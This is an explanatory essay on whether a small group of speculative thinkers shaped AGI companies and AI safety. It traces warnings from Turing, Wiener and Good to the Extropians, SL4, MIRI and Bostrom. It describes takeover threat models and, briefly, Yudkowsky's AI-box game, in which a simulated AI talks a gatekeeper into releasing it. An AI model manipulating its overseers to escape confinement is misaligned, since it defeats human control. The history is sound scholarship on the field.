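# Did a Small Group of Speculative Thinkers Drive AGI Development and AI Safety?

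## What does the claim say, and what would count as evidence for it?

Around 2002, Shane Legg, an AI researcher from New Zealand, suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to a former employer who needed a book title. In 2010, he co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, to build AGI, according to a 2023 TIME profile. Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, also counts Legg among the eleven founders of AI safety, the field that tries to keep such machines from doing harm.

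The same man therefore appears in the story of how companies came to pursue human-level AI and of how people came to fear it, and he is not the only one. This overlap has led to the larger claim that a few people drove both today's AI companies and the safety field. In this account, they were active on the mailing lists, blogs and conference circuits of the 1990s and 2000s, and took human-level and superhuman machines seriously when most researchers did not. Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on how its terms are defined.

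### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual tasks people can do. Engineers build narrow AI for one kind of task, such as playing chess. The researcher Ben Goertzel first planned to call his book "Real AI". He told MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, that he changed his mind because narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense (*Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, 2013).

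Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Many early writers expected it to follow soon after AGI through an intelligence explosion, in which machines able to design better machines improve themselves at an accelerating rate. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so the term excludes a disaster that kills millions but from which civilisation recovers.

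These ideas circulated in several overlapping communities. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to surpass human biological limits; the Extropians were its best-known organised group in the 1990s. The rationalist community grew from 2006 on around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligence might kill everyone. Yudkowsky was also the central figure of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

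Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of doing good. The philosopher Richard Chappell told AFP, for an explainer in The Standard, that its three big causes are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, so a committed effective altruist may have no particular interest in AI. The movement is linked to AI through its ties to the rationalists, its funding, and longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety and spends mainly the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

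Insiders use the claim about the small group to give credit. In Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at an effective altruism conference, says that without "those pioneers" nobody would take the issue very seriously even today. Critics use the claim to question the whole enterprise. The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru did so with "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven linked ideologies that Mathur (2026) spells out in *P(doom)*. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, does so by tracing the excitement about AGI to beliefs from the fringes of the tech industry. Politicians use the claim to dismiss concerns about AI. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes the Trump administration's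 attacks on effective altruism as a way to discredit a much broader anxiety about AI.

### Two meanings of "AI safety"

AI ethics is the research field that mainly studies AI's present harms, such as discrimination, surveillance and concentrated power. Whether it is a separate field from AI safety or part of it depends on the definition of AI safety.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, call the broad definition the Safety Conception. It counts a research project as AI safety exactly when the project aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, which includes research on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation. They call the narrow definition, under which the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harms from future systems, the Catastrophic Conception.

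The two philosophers argue that many researchers profess the broad definition but work by the narrow one. They point to the AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work, whose stated reason for existing is mainly the danger that powerful AI with the wrong goals poses to civilisation. They also quote a 2024 study in which Ahmed and colleagues examine AI safety as an epistemic community, a network of people who share beliefs, methods and standards of evidence and produce knowledge together. Ahmed and colleagues describe the members as interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events.

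Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the broad definition. They think it explains what the various research programmes have in common and encourages people to judge each effort to prevent harm on its merits. But it may exclude some research, such as work on whether a company's power is legitimate, because that work need not be about preventing harm.

How small the founding group looks depends on whether "AI safety" is defined narrowly or broadly. Under the narrow definition, Ngo can name the founders in one short list. Under the broad one, the list would also include Joy Buolamwini, Safiya Noble and Gebru, whose work on algorithmic bias Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite, and arguably the safety engineers who were analysing hazards in other kinds of machines well before 2000. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject a stricter view, that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. That view would exclude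 some of the best-known early figures, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose theoretical arguments about superintelligence do not use engineering methods.

The claim is worth testing only if "AI safety" is meant in the narrow sense, because nobody contends that Yudkowsky's circle founded the study of biased algorithms. But a finding about the narrow field does not apply to everything now called AI safety, and people on all sides of the argument tend to treat it as if it did.

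### Small, speculative, and the cause of what followed

The claim has three parts: the group was small, its members were unusually speculative, and they caused what came after. Each can be true while the others are false. A small group of speculative writers may have had no effect on industry, if the AGI companies grew out of advances in machine learning that the group did not influence. Or the decisive people may have been few but conventional thinkers, such as investors. The answers may also differ between building AGI and warning about it.

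**Small.** People who worked on building AGI describe a tiny field. *Origin of the Term AGI* (2019), a blog post, relays Peter Voss's account. Voss, another early AGI developer, recalled that shortly after 2000 he and a few colleagues could find about a dozen other researchers working in the same direction. Goertzel had to search for enough contributors to fill his book, *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007). In the preface, he and Pennachin conceded that AGI work had so far kept "a very low profile" among scientists.

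These counts cover only people who explicitly set out to engineer general intelligence in the near term. The group would run to many thousands if it included everyone whose research went into today's AI models. If the count started in the 1950s, it would include much of the first generation of AI researchers, who expected human-level machines within a few decades. The number of people who warned about AI also depends on whom one counts. There were only eleven founders, but they had an unknown number of readers, some of whom later took the jobs and gave the money.

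**Speculative** is often used as an insult, and in that sense it can't help test the claim. A workable definition is reasoning that went far beyond the evidence then available, took place outside normal peer review, and concerned systems that did not exist. To apply it, one takes a dated text and asks what its author could have known on that date, who checked the argument before it appeared, and whether anyone could have run an experiment on its subject. Yudkowsky's online warnings of the 2000s meet all three conditions. Legg's doctoral thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", is a mixed case because it was about a kind of machine nobody had built, but academic examiners had to pass it. Mixed cases are probably more common among the builders, who sooner or later have to produce something other people can try.

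A speculative argument may still be right. TIME reported that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, had long dismissed Legg's forecast of when human-level AI would arrive, but adopted similar dates in 2023. Their later agreement does not change how much evidence Legg had when he made the forecast. Whether an argument is speculative also does not depend on its author's credentials. Bostrom was an academic philosopher at Oxford whose arguments about superintelligence went far beyond anything he could observe, while a self-taught programmer who reports a careful experiment on an existing system is not speculating.

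The word "unusually" also implies a comparison. Leading AI researchers of the 1960s publicly promised that the problem of creating AI would be solved within a generation, so the claims of early AGI enthusiasts should be compared with what respected scientists have actually said rather than with an ideal of scientific caution.

The claim that these people drove later events is a counterfactual one about what would have happened without them. Brandes's remark implies a very strong version, that without the pioneers there would be no serious concern even now. Weaker versions are that they brought the concern forward by some years, or that it would have come anyway and they only settled its vocabulary and first institutions.

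The naming of AGI is a small example of how the test works. Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he learned some years later that Mark Gubrud, a Maryland researcher, had used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, meanwhile, was using "strong AI" for much the same idea. Without Legg, the idea would still have had a name, and possibly the same one. Goertzel's part is harder to replace, because Gubrud's article did not make the phrase common. Goertzel put it on the cover of a book and kept using it until others did too.

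For the building of AGI, the corresponding question is whether large technology companies would have pursued it without DeepMind's example. For the warnings, it is whether established researchers would have become alarmed on their own once the machines became capable enough. The building and the warnings may also cause each other, since a person who hears that a technology could end the world may conclude that they should build it first.

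### What evidence there is, and what is wrong with it

Archives of mailing lists, blogs and papers are the best evidence on whether the early thinkers were speculative, because they record what people believed before anyone knew how things would turn out. They also help show who belonged to the group. Their main weakness is that they mostly leave out computer scientists who worried about AI only in private or in conversation with colleagues, so the people who wrote in public may look more alone than they were.

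Memoirs and interviews fill some of the gaps, and they are often the only source on who persuaded whom. But participants have an interest in overstating their own role, and even honest memories drift that way. Accounts differ, for example, on who proposed the term "artificial general intelligence" for a book cover. Goertzel writes that he emailed friends for suggestions and Legg came up with it. *Origin of the Term AGI* gives Voss's account, in which he, Goertzel and Legg chose it together. On another occasion, Goertzel was unsure whether Legg or Voss had proposed it. None of them need be dishonest, but recollections of how a company or a research field began deserve at least as much caution as these.

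Company and court records are mainly evidence about causation. Founding documents and private emails show which reasons people gave each other when they committed money or left a job. But founders write mission statements to attract staff and investors, and each side in a lawsuit puts forward the emails that help its case.

Surveys can show how large a community is and what its members think, though the samples tend to be small or self-selected. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) uses 17 interviews with AI safety experts, which is enough to show how they disagree but too few to show how common any opinion is. In the 2024 survey of effective altruists that Forlini cites, the average age was 32.4, so the average respondent was about eight in 2000. Such a survey describes the movement as it is now and gives hardly any information about who started it.

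Citation and funding data do not depend on anyone's memory. But citations record whom researchers acknowledge, which is a poor guide to whom they read when much of the reading was on blogs. Funding data show connections, but not what would have happened without the funding. For example, Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). The grant connects a funder close to effective altruism with a company building AGI, but it does not show whether OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere.

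Forecasting records help in judging whether the speculation was any good, which matters for deciding how much credit or blame the speculators deserve. But people remember successful predictions better than failed ones, and many old predictions are too vague to score. Even a clear prediction can be hard to assess. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50%. He told TIME that he had reached this estimate about a decade earlier, after reading Kurzweil, but his own account is the only evidence for that earlier date. And because he gave even odds, neither outcome in 2028 will by itself prove him right or wrong.

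No record can show directly what would have happened without the group. The closest substitute is to look for people who came to the same goal or the same fear without any contact with the group, as Gubrud came to the same phrase, and see how far they got.

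## Who warned about superhuman machines before 2000, and were they outsiders?

The founders of AI set out to build general intelligence, and several eminent scientists of their time publicly warned about superhuman machines. These warnings came decades before LessWrong existed, so the fear did not originate in a fringe community. It is harder to say whether people would have acted on it without one.

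### The original aim of AI

In August 1955, four researchers proposed that ten men spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College working on what they called artificial intelligence. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. The four wanted machines that use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. This was AGI research about half a century before the term caught on. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems that summer. They also thought a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, but did not suggest that this could be dangerous.

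All four proposers held respected positions. Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had founded information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester managed information research at IBM. Marvin Minsky was a junior fellow at Harvard, and John McCarthy taught mathematics at Dartmouth.

Herbert Simon, another pioneer of AI and later a Nobel laureate in economics, made the best-known forecast of the period. He wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work that a man can do". Writers usually date the remark to 1965, when it appeared in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, but Muehlhauser (2016) dates it to 1960 in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon had fully human-level machines in mind, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs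 such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with others face to face. But people can keep a comparative advantage even over machines that do everything better, by working where the machines' lead is smallest, so the passage qualifies Simon's forecast about employment more than his forecast about machines.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

Alan Turing worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, he argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". He said they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). The article *Mocking AI Panic* quotes him calling the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically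 remote". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023), a history of the worry about AI and human extinction, cites his admission that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views on machine intelligence.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes the danger he identified in a 1960 *Science* article as the difficulty of making sure that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what people actually want. AI safety researchers now call this the alignment problem. A machine may act so fast that nobody can step in before the damage is done, so its purpose has to be right from the start. Wiener also noticed that people want such a machine to be both intelligent and obedient, and that these two aims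 conflict. His warning requires fewer assumptions than Turing's, because the machine doesn't have to be cleverer than people in general, only fast, effective and hard to stop.

I. J. Good, a British statistician, made the argument that later writers relied on most. In a 1965 paper, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Burden and colleagues reprint the central passage, whose argument has five steps.

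1. Somebody will build an ultraintelligent machine. This is conjecture. Good thought it "more probable than not" before the year 2000, but he had no result from which to derive a date, and his guesses moved. Muehlhauser found that in 1959 Good expected a useful artificial brain in twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978, and in 1970 he moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years.

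2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. Good needed no conjecture here, since engineers do it every day.

3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines. This follows only in part. By definition the machine is a better designer than any one person, but its own designers would probably be a large team drawing on decades of other people's work. A better design also has to be possible with the materials and computing power at hand.

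4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. This is the boldest conjecture of the five, and Good's adverb stands where an argument should be. Suppose that research speed rises in proportion to the designer's ability, and that each doubling of ability takes *r* times as much work as the one before. The time per doubling then changes by a factor of *r*/2 at each round. If *r* is below 2, the doublings come faster and faster. If *r* is above 2, they slow down, even though each machine is still better than the last. Good had no data on *r*, and no machine existed from which he could have got any.

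5. The machine would leave human intelligence far behind, and people would never need to invent anything else, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The first part follows if step 4 holds. The proviso is a separate assumption, and Good gave no reason to expect docility. Most of what AI safety researchers now work on falls under that proviso.

Good opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he did not write it mainly as a warning. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023), a historical article based on archives, observes that Good acknowledged the human race might become redundant but gave most of his pages to theories that could help build the machine. So at least as early as 1965, one person was both warning about such machines and trying to help build them,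 as Shane Legg later did.

The British warnings were also less independent than they look. Turing, Good and Donald Michie, who later led AI research at Edinburgh, had worked together as codebreakers at Bletchley Park during the war. Powell describes Good as Michie's "best friend" there. The idea of machines taking over seems to have spread partly through a small circle of acquaintances, even among eminent scientists.

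### What the profession thought in 1972

The best evidence of how far the worry had spread among ordinary researchers is a poll that Michie (1973) reported in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, an article in *Nature*. The poll, taken the year before, covered sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines called the risk "negligible". Most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Most also thought that success in machine intelligence would enhance human intellectual and cultural life.

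Roughly half of the researchers who answered saw a real risk in the long-run aim of their own field. Most respondents thought that aim was more than 20 years away. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, puts the median at fifty years, which was further off than in almost all later surveys up to the time she wrote. She warns that respondents seem to have had only five options, so some who meant thirty-five years may have rounded up to fifty.

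The poll has other weaknesses. Michie did not report how many people skipped the takeover question, or what respondents understood by "takeover". *Michie Survey*, by AI Impacts, finds it unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself, though Powell's archival work suggests that he did, since Michie gave the same questionnaire to colleagues at a meeting that year. Researchers who expected human-level machines after 2022 could also tick "substantial" without having to change their current work.

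In June 1972, Michie brought McCarthy and eight other men, nearly all from AI research or the computer industry, to a villa on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. Powell found that they listed as dangers losing control because people could not understand complex systems, help for "political megalomaniacs", and "international cut-throat competition" in machine intelligence. They also discussed remedies, and Michie recommended procedures for auditing computer programs and research on programs that understand other programs.

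The participants then put the matter off. McCarthy thought that programs more intelligent than humans in every way were probably possible, but that it was "too early to speculate" about the consequences. In their signed conclusion, the participants called for no action and asked for more time for the technology to develop. Powell considers this plea disingenuous, because they had just spent days speculating. She thinks that they were protecting their funding and that some of them, McCarthy above all, trusted AI to solve the problems it created. The charge about funding fits Michie best, because he had planned the meeting around threats alone and benefits were added to the agenda as his funding came to be at risk. The evidence for the other participants is weaker, as Powell acknowledges when she calls for further research on them.

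### The retreat to narrow problems

Michie's funding was at risk because AI researchers had promised too much. Simon had said in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that McCarthy started Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In 1966, an American advisory committee reported that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no prospect of any soon, and the government cancelled its funding for translation projects.

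Some of the most notorious promises may never have been made. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, which would then teach itself to genius level within months. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser lists enough errors in the article to make the denial believable. The respondents in Michie's poll were more cautious, but outsiders judged the field by the public promises.

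In Britain, James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, assessed AI in a report submitted in 1972 and published in 1973. He recommended moving money from building robots to industrial and biomedical applications. Michie's group was building a robot called Freddy that could identify and assemble the parts of a toy car. Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory argued against Lighthill in a televised debate, and lost, according to Scroll.in. Official policy was less hostile than the report. *Comments on Martin Lam's Article*, a commentary, points out that the chairman of the Science Research Council had commissioned Lighthill personally, and that the council remained formally committed to a review that earmarked machine intelligence for more support. Still, the standard histories hold that the report led the government to end AI funding at all but two British universities.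 In the United States, the military research agency DARPA cut its spending on AI at about the same time.

The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, whose history Muehlhauser quotes, regarded 1975 to 1985 as a boom rather than a collapse, because useful applications kept attracting funding. But these applications were narrow. Researchers turned to expert systems, which copy a specialist's decisions in one domain. One such program, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. A researcher who wanted funding in those years had good reason to work on programs like R1 rather than on general intelligence.

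Norms about what researchers could respectably say also changed. The AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that his field had always been "on the border of respectability". In 1984, at the height of the boom in expert systems, he chaired a panel on how to avoid an "AI winter" by disciplining researchers' own claims. In a collection of published forecasts of human-level AI, Muehlhauser found only three made between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. Contractors for MIRI assembled that collection and may have missed forecasts outside their own circles, but three in about two decades is still few. The shortage affected warnings as much as promises, because anyone warning of superhuman machines must first say that such machines may come, and by the mid-1970s that kind of statement had embarrassed the field.

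### Solomonoff, Moravec and Vinge

Three writers kept making such statements. Ray Solomonoff had attended the Dartmouth workshop and founded algorithmic probability, a mathematical theory of prediction from data that Legg's thesis later built on. By the 1980s he worked mostly on his own, outside any large laboratory. His 1985 paper "The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence" gave a simple model of Good's intelligence explosion. Research makes computing cheaper, cheaper computing allows more machine researchers, and they speed up the research. In the model, this loop reaches infinity at a finite date, which he called the "infinity point", though he expected real limits to intervene first. The mathematics is sound, but he was guessing that more researchers bring proportionally faster progress.

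Moravec ran a mobile robot laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, so he could claim more practical knowledge than most. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated the computing power of the human brain and extended the historical trend in computer power to predict when machines would match it. His dates were about 2010 for a supercomputer and 2030 for a personal computer. He treated computing power as the main obstacle, whereas the Dartmouth proposers had thought it was people's inability to write the programs. Moravec saw that intelligent machines might displace humanity, but he regarded them as its descendants and argued for building them quickly, partly as a protection against other dangers. A university press published the book, but its predictions were still speculative, and his work with robots could not confirm them.

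Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote prize-winning science fiction. In a 1993 essay on the "technological singularity", presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He took the mechanism from Good. Burden and colleagues quote him as writing that if people could neither prevent nor confine the singularity, one possibility was the "physical extinction of the human race". He doubted that confinement would work, since the machine would outwit its keepers. Vinge had no research record in AI, and the astronomer Martin Rees later placed him and Ray Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe".

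Over four decades, the people willing to publish such warnings became less eminent, from Turing and Wiener to a novelist with a university post. Their reasoning did not become much more speculative. Turing was also describing machines that did not exist, and his work on computability gave him no special knowledge of how they would behave once built.

### Warnings without a research field

Michie came closest to turning the worry into organised research. After the Lake Como meeting he asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, and in 1974, 1975 and 1976 he tried to hold a second conference. According to Powell, he could not find the money or enough participants. His most faithful correspondent on the subject was a banker, Lord Balfour of Burleigh, who told him that the others showed "rather little support". In 1970 Good suggested an association to study the consequences of ultraintelligent machines,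 but there is no sign that anyone set one up. Turing had died in 1954 and Wiener in 1964. Solomonoff, Moravec and Vinge wrote about the subject but did not recruit researchers.

This history counts against the strongest version of the claim, that nobody would take the danger seriously without the later pioneers. Famous scientists had already raised it, and many of their colleagues agreed when Michie asked them. But for almost fifty years their agreement led to no journal, salaried posts or research programme. One explanation is that there was nothing to experiment on yet. Another is that everyone with the standing to start a field already had a field of their own to protect, unlike the students and outsiders who took up the question on mailing lists in the 1990s.

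## How did a community worried about AI form?

The Extropians started their mailing list in 1991. Their name plays on entropy, the natural tendency towards decay, which they believed living beings should be able to defy. Members wrote to each other about life extension, nanotechnology, uploading minds to computers and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). They also discussed AI, and on the whole they wanted it to come sooner.

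Several people who later warned about AI met there. Robin Hanson, who had worked on AI for Lockheed and NASA before he became an economist, joined when the list opened. Nick Bostrom, then a Swedish graduate student, joined in 1995. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a teenager who had left school to teach himself, was posting often by the mid-1990s. Ben Goertzel, who later popularised the term AGI and tried to build it, took part in the same discussions.

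One exchange suggests how few people discussed superintelligence seriously. In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vernor Vinge's essay about the singularity, and 13 did. Many more may have read the discussion without commenting.

In 2000 Yudkowsky opened a narrower list, SL4, and its first message went out on 6 February. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of his scale for how strange a future a person can contemplate calmly. Many early posts were still about how to reach the singularity. *Paths to the Singularity*, for instance, compared nanotechnology, genetic engineering, brain implants and AI as routes to it.

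SL4 members also tried something close to an experiment. In March 2002 Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box, and another member, Nathan Russell, played a gatekeeper who could win just by refusing to let it out. Russell let it out after they talked by text. Yudkowsky also won the next two games, but later reported losing two others. The players kept the conversations private, so nobody else can judge what persuaded the gatekeepers. A handful of role-playing games among acquaintances is also weak evidence about real machines.

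### A plan to build superintelligence by 2010

In the late 1990s, Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence as soon as possible. He told the Extropians in June 1999 that a futurist sees possibilities while a "Singularitarian" sees goals, and that he had started to map a path to his own goal (Yudkowsky, 1999). The result, *The Plan to Singularity*, was published on January 1, 2000. It set 2010 as the target date and called 2005 preferable (Yudkowsky, 2000).

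The plan began with volunteers around the world writing an open-source AI architecture. Companies would use it to write and debug software more cheaply, and their demand would turn it into an industry. On that base, a team would build a "seed AI", a program that was less intelligent than a human at first but could redesign itself, then use the intelligence it gained to redesign itself again. A nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, would fund the prototype and the final project. It would start with one or two full-time developers, and Yudkowsky hoped Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually pay for most of it. He wanted supporters to oppose any regulation of AI development and evade any that passed. If necessary, the programmers would move to Australia or China.

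Yudkowsky was in a hurry to build a superintelligence because he feared human extinction. He considered nanotechnology the technology most likely to cause it, probably through war, and thought that a superintelligence had to arrive first to prevent it. He estimated the deadline as 2010. Over the next few years, he changed his mind about where the danger lay.

In May 2000 Yudkowsky discussed the proposed nonprofit with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. The three founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July. That September another Extropian, Natasha Vita-More, asked whether the institute would study the coming singularity or "exercise a belief system". "Neither," Yudkowsky (2000) replied. "We're here to build the superintelligence." By then he had declared much of the plan obsolete, but only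 because he thought a small private team could do the job with fewer resources.

### The argument that changed his mind

Yudkowsky had assumed that a superintelligence would be good, and he had an argument for building one even if it was not. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructs this argument as he held it in 1997. Let *p* be the probability that life has no meaning, in which case every outcome has value zero. Then

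expected value of an action = *p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × (its value if life does have meaning).

The first term, which covers the case where life has no meaning, is the same whatever anyone does. It therefore cannot affect the choice, and people should act as if life has meaning. Philosophers have failed for 2,500 years to find out what that meaning is, so humanity needs a superintelligence to work it out. If the superintelligence then wiped everyone out, either that was right, or nothing was right and building it was no worse than any other act.

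The cancellation is sound arithmetic, although Yudkowsky later pointed out that it works just as well if everything has an equal value of 100. His mistake came after that step, when he assumed, without realizing it, that any mind that discovered what was right would be bound to do it.

Yudkowsky gave up this view in stages. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he asked whether a superhuman mind would be benevolent and how designers could make it so, but he still regarded this as a precaution. He later wrote in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that in 2001 he believed builders should prefer a design they knew to be friendly over one they were unsure about, but did not think he knew whether a superintelligence could really turn everything within reach into paperclips. In 2002 a reader, Emil Gilliam, remarked that the AI in Yudkowsky's latest draft looked much like a human mind. Yudkowsky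 answered that a completely alien mind would probably be too difficult for engineers to build.

He found the decisive idea while writing a science-fiction story. The plot involved a physical effect with no mind at all that forced a particular outcome to happen. Yudkowsky compared it with human intelligence and with natural selection, and saw that all three squeeze the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimisation process. In a machine it needs a model, which predicts the outcomes of each possible action, and a utility function *U*, which scores those outcomes. The machine takes the action *a* with the highest value of

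Σ P(outcome | *a*) × U(outcome),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. A more intelligent machine predicts better and considers more actions, but *U* is a separate part, and a designer can put any function there. Yudkowsky looked back at his 1997 design and concluded that it would have pointlessly wiped out humanity. It would have filled space with general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

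The argument shows that a highly intelligent AI can have harmful goals, but not how likely engineers are to build one, and Yudkowsky had no system on which to test this. A commenter called Roko objected under the post that not every mind is an optimiser of this kind, and that he had seen no evidence that self-modifying minds become one. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not fit the description but stood by the idea. The mathematics was conventional, since AI researchers in general were moving towards modelling their systems as rational agents that maximise expected value, as Burden and colleagues observe.

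Yudkowsky is unsure which year this happened, and one commenter remembered it as about a year earlier than he did. The dated texts suggest a gradual change. In September 2000 he promised the Extropians a superintelligence, and by April 2001 he had released a draft of *Creating Friendly AI*.

The institute's purpose changed more slowly than its founder's opinions. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives its mission from 2000 to 2006 as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2007 the mission became the development of "safe, stable, and self-modifying" AGI. The 2010 version added a research community and humanity's survival. In 2013 the aim became to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and building one became something the institute might do "as necessary". For much of its first decade, the best-known organisation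 warning about AGI was also helping people who wanted to build it. The same timeline records that the institute made Goertzel its director of research in 2007 and a year later helped him found OpenCog, an open-source AI project.

### Bostrom's route through the universities

In a 1997 paper on what philosophers could usefully predict, Bostrom asked what would motivate a superintelligence and whether anyone could program it to be good. The questions were two in a long list, and he did not try to answer them there. That same year, Yudkowsky took it for granted that he knew what a superintelligence's goals would be.

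Nick Bostrom took degrees in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience, and finished a doctorate at the London School of Economics in 2000. In 1998 he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to give transhumanism a more academically respectable form than it had on the Extropians list. By 2003 he had a postdoctoral position at Oxford.

A donation from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur who wrote about the future, made Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute possible. According to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of it funded the institute, with enough to support a few people for three years. Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point in winning Martin over, though institute legend credits a university dinner. One of Bostrom's first hires was Anders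 Sandberg, another Swede from the Extropians list. The institute's researchers had temporary contracts and did not have to teach.

In its first years, the Future of Humanity Institute worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. Its staff gave more time to AI in the early 2010s, when machine learning began to advance quickly, and an AI chapter in Nick Bostrom's planned book on catastrophic risks grew into *Superintelligence*. The institute's early members fit the description of a small group of speculative thinkers, but they didn't make AI their main subject until progress elsewhere in computer science led them to.

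Bostrom could offer Yudkowsky a way into academic publishing. He became an adviser to the Singularity Institute in 2004, and he co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), an Oxford University Press volume with two chapters by Yudkowsky. They later wrote a paper together, and Ough regards this as when Yudkowsky's ideas entered academia. Yudkowsky needed the help because the Singularity Institute had published little peer-reviewed work. In March 2012, it had more peer-reviewed publications forthcoming that year than it had produced from 2001 to 2011.

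Yudkowsky could spend years on a question that was one of several for Bostrom. His 2001 text already contained the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, which Bostrom named "differential technological development" the following year. The order of publication does not prove that Bostrom took the idea from Yudkowsky, because they corresponded often and it may have grown out of their letters.

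One drawback of the self-taught route was a lack of contact with related academic work. In January 2006 Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were no major works on his subject to cite. But I. J. Good had written about it repeatedly since 1959, and a separate group of academics had been publishing on the ethics of machines since the early 1990s. The academics mostly dealt with less powerful systems, and the two groups hardly read each other's work.

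### How online discussion became paid work

In April 2003 Yudkowsky wrote on SL4 that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he planned a book on rationality to attract such people. He first wrote the material as blog posts. Hanson launched the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky posted there almost daily on probability, mental biases, ethics and AI. He believed humanity might get only one attempt at superintelligence and would therefore have to foresee its dangers by reasoning alone, so he wanted to train people to reason well. In February 2009 he set up LessWrong, where readers could publish their own posts.

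The writing helped the institute attract fellows and donors. The institute started a visiting fellows programme in 2009, with stays of several weeks, and many of the fellows had first come across it through LessWrong. In 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing a Harry Potter novel online, in chapters, about a boy who thinks like a scientist. At least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 had discovered it through that story.

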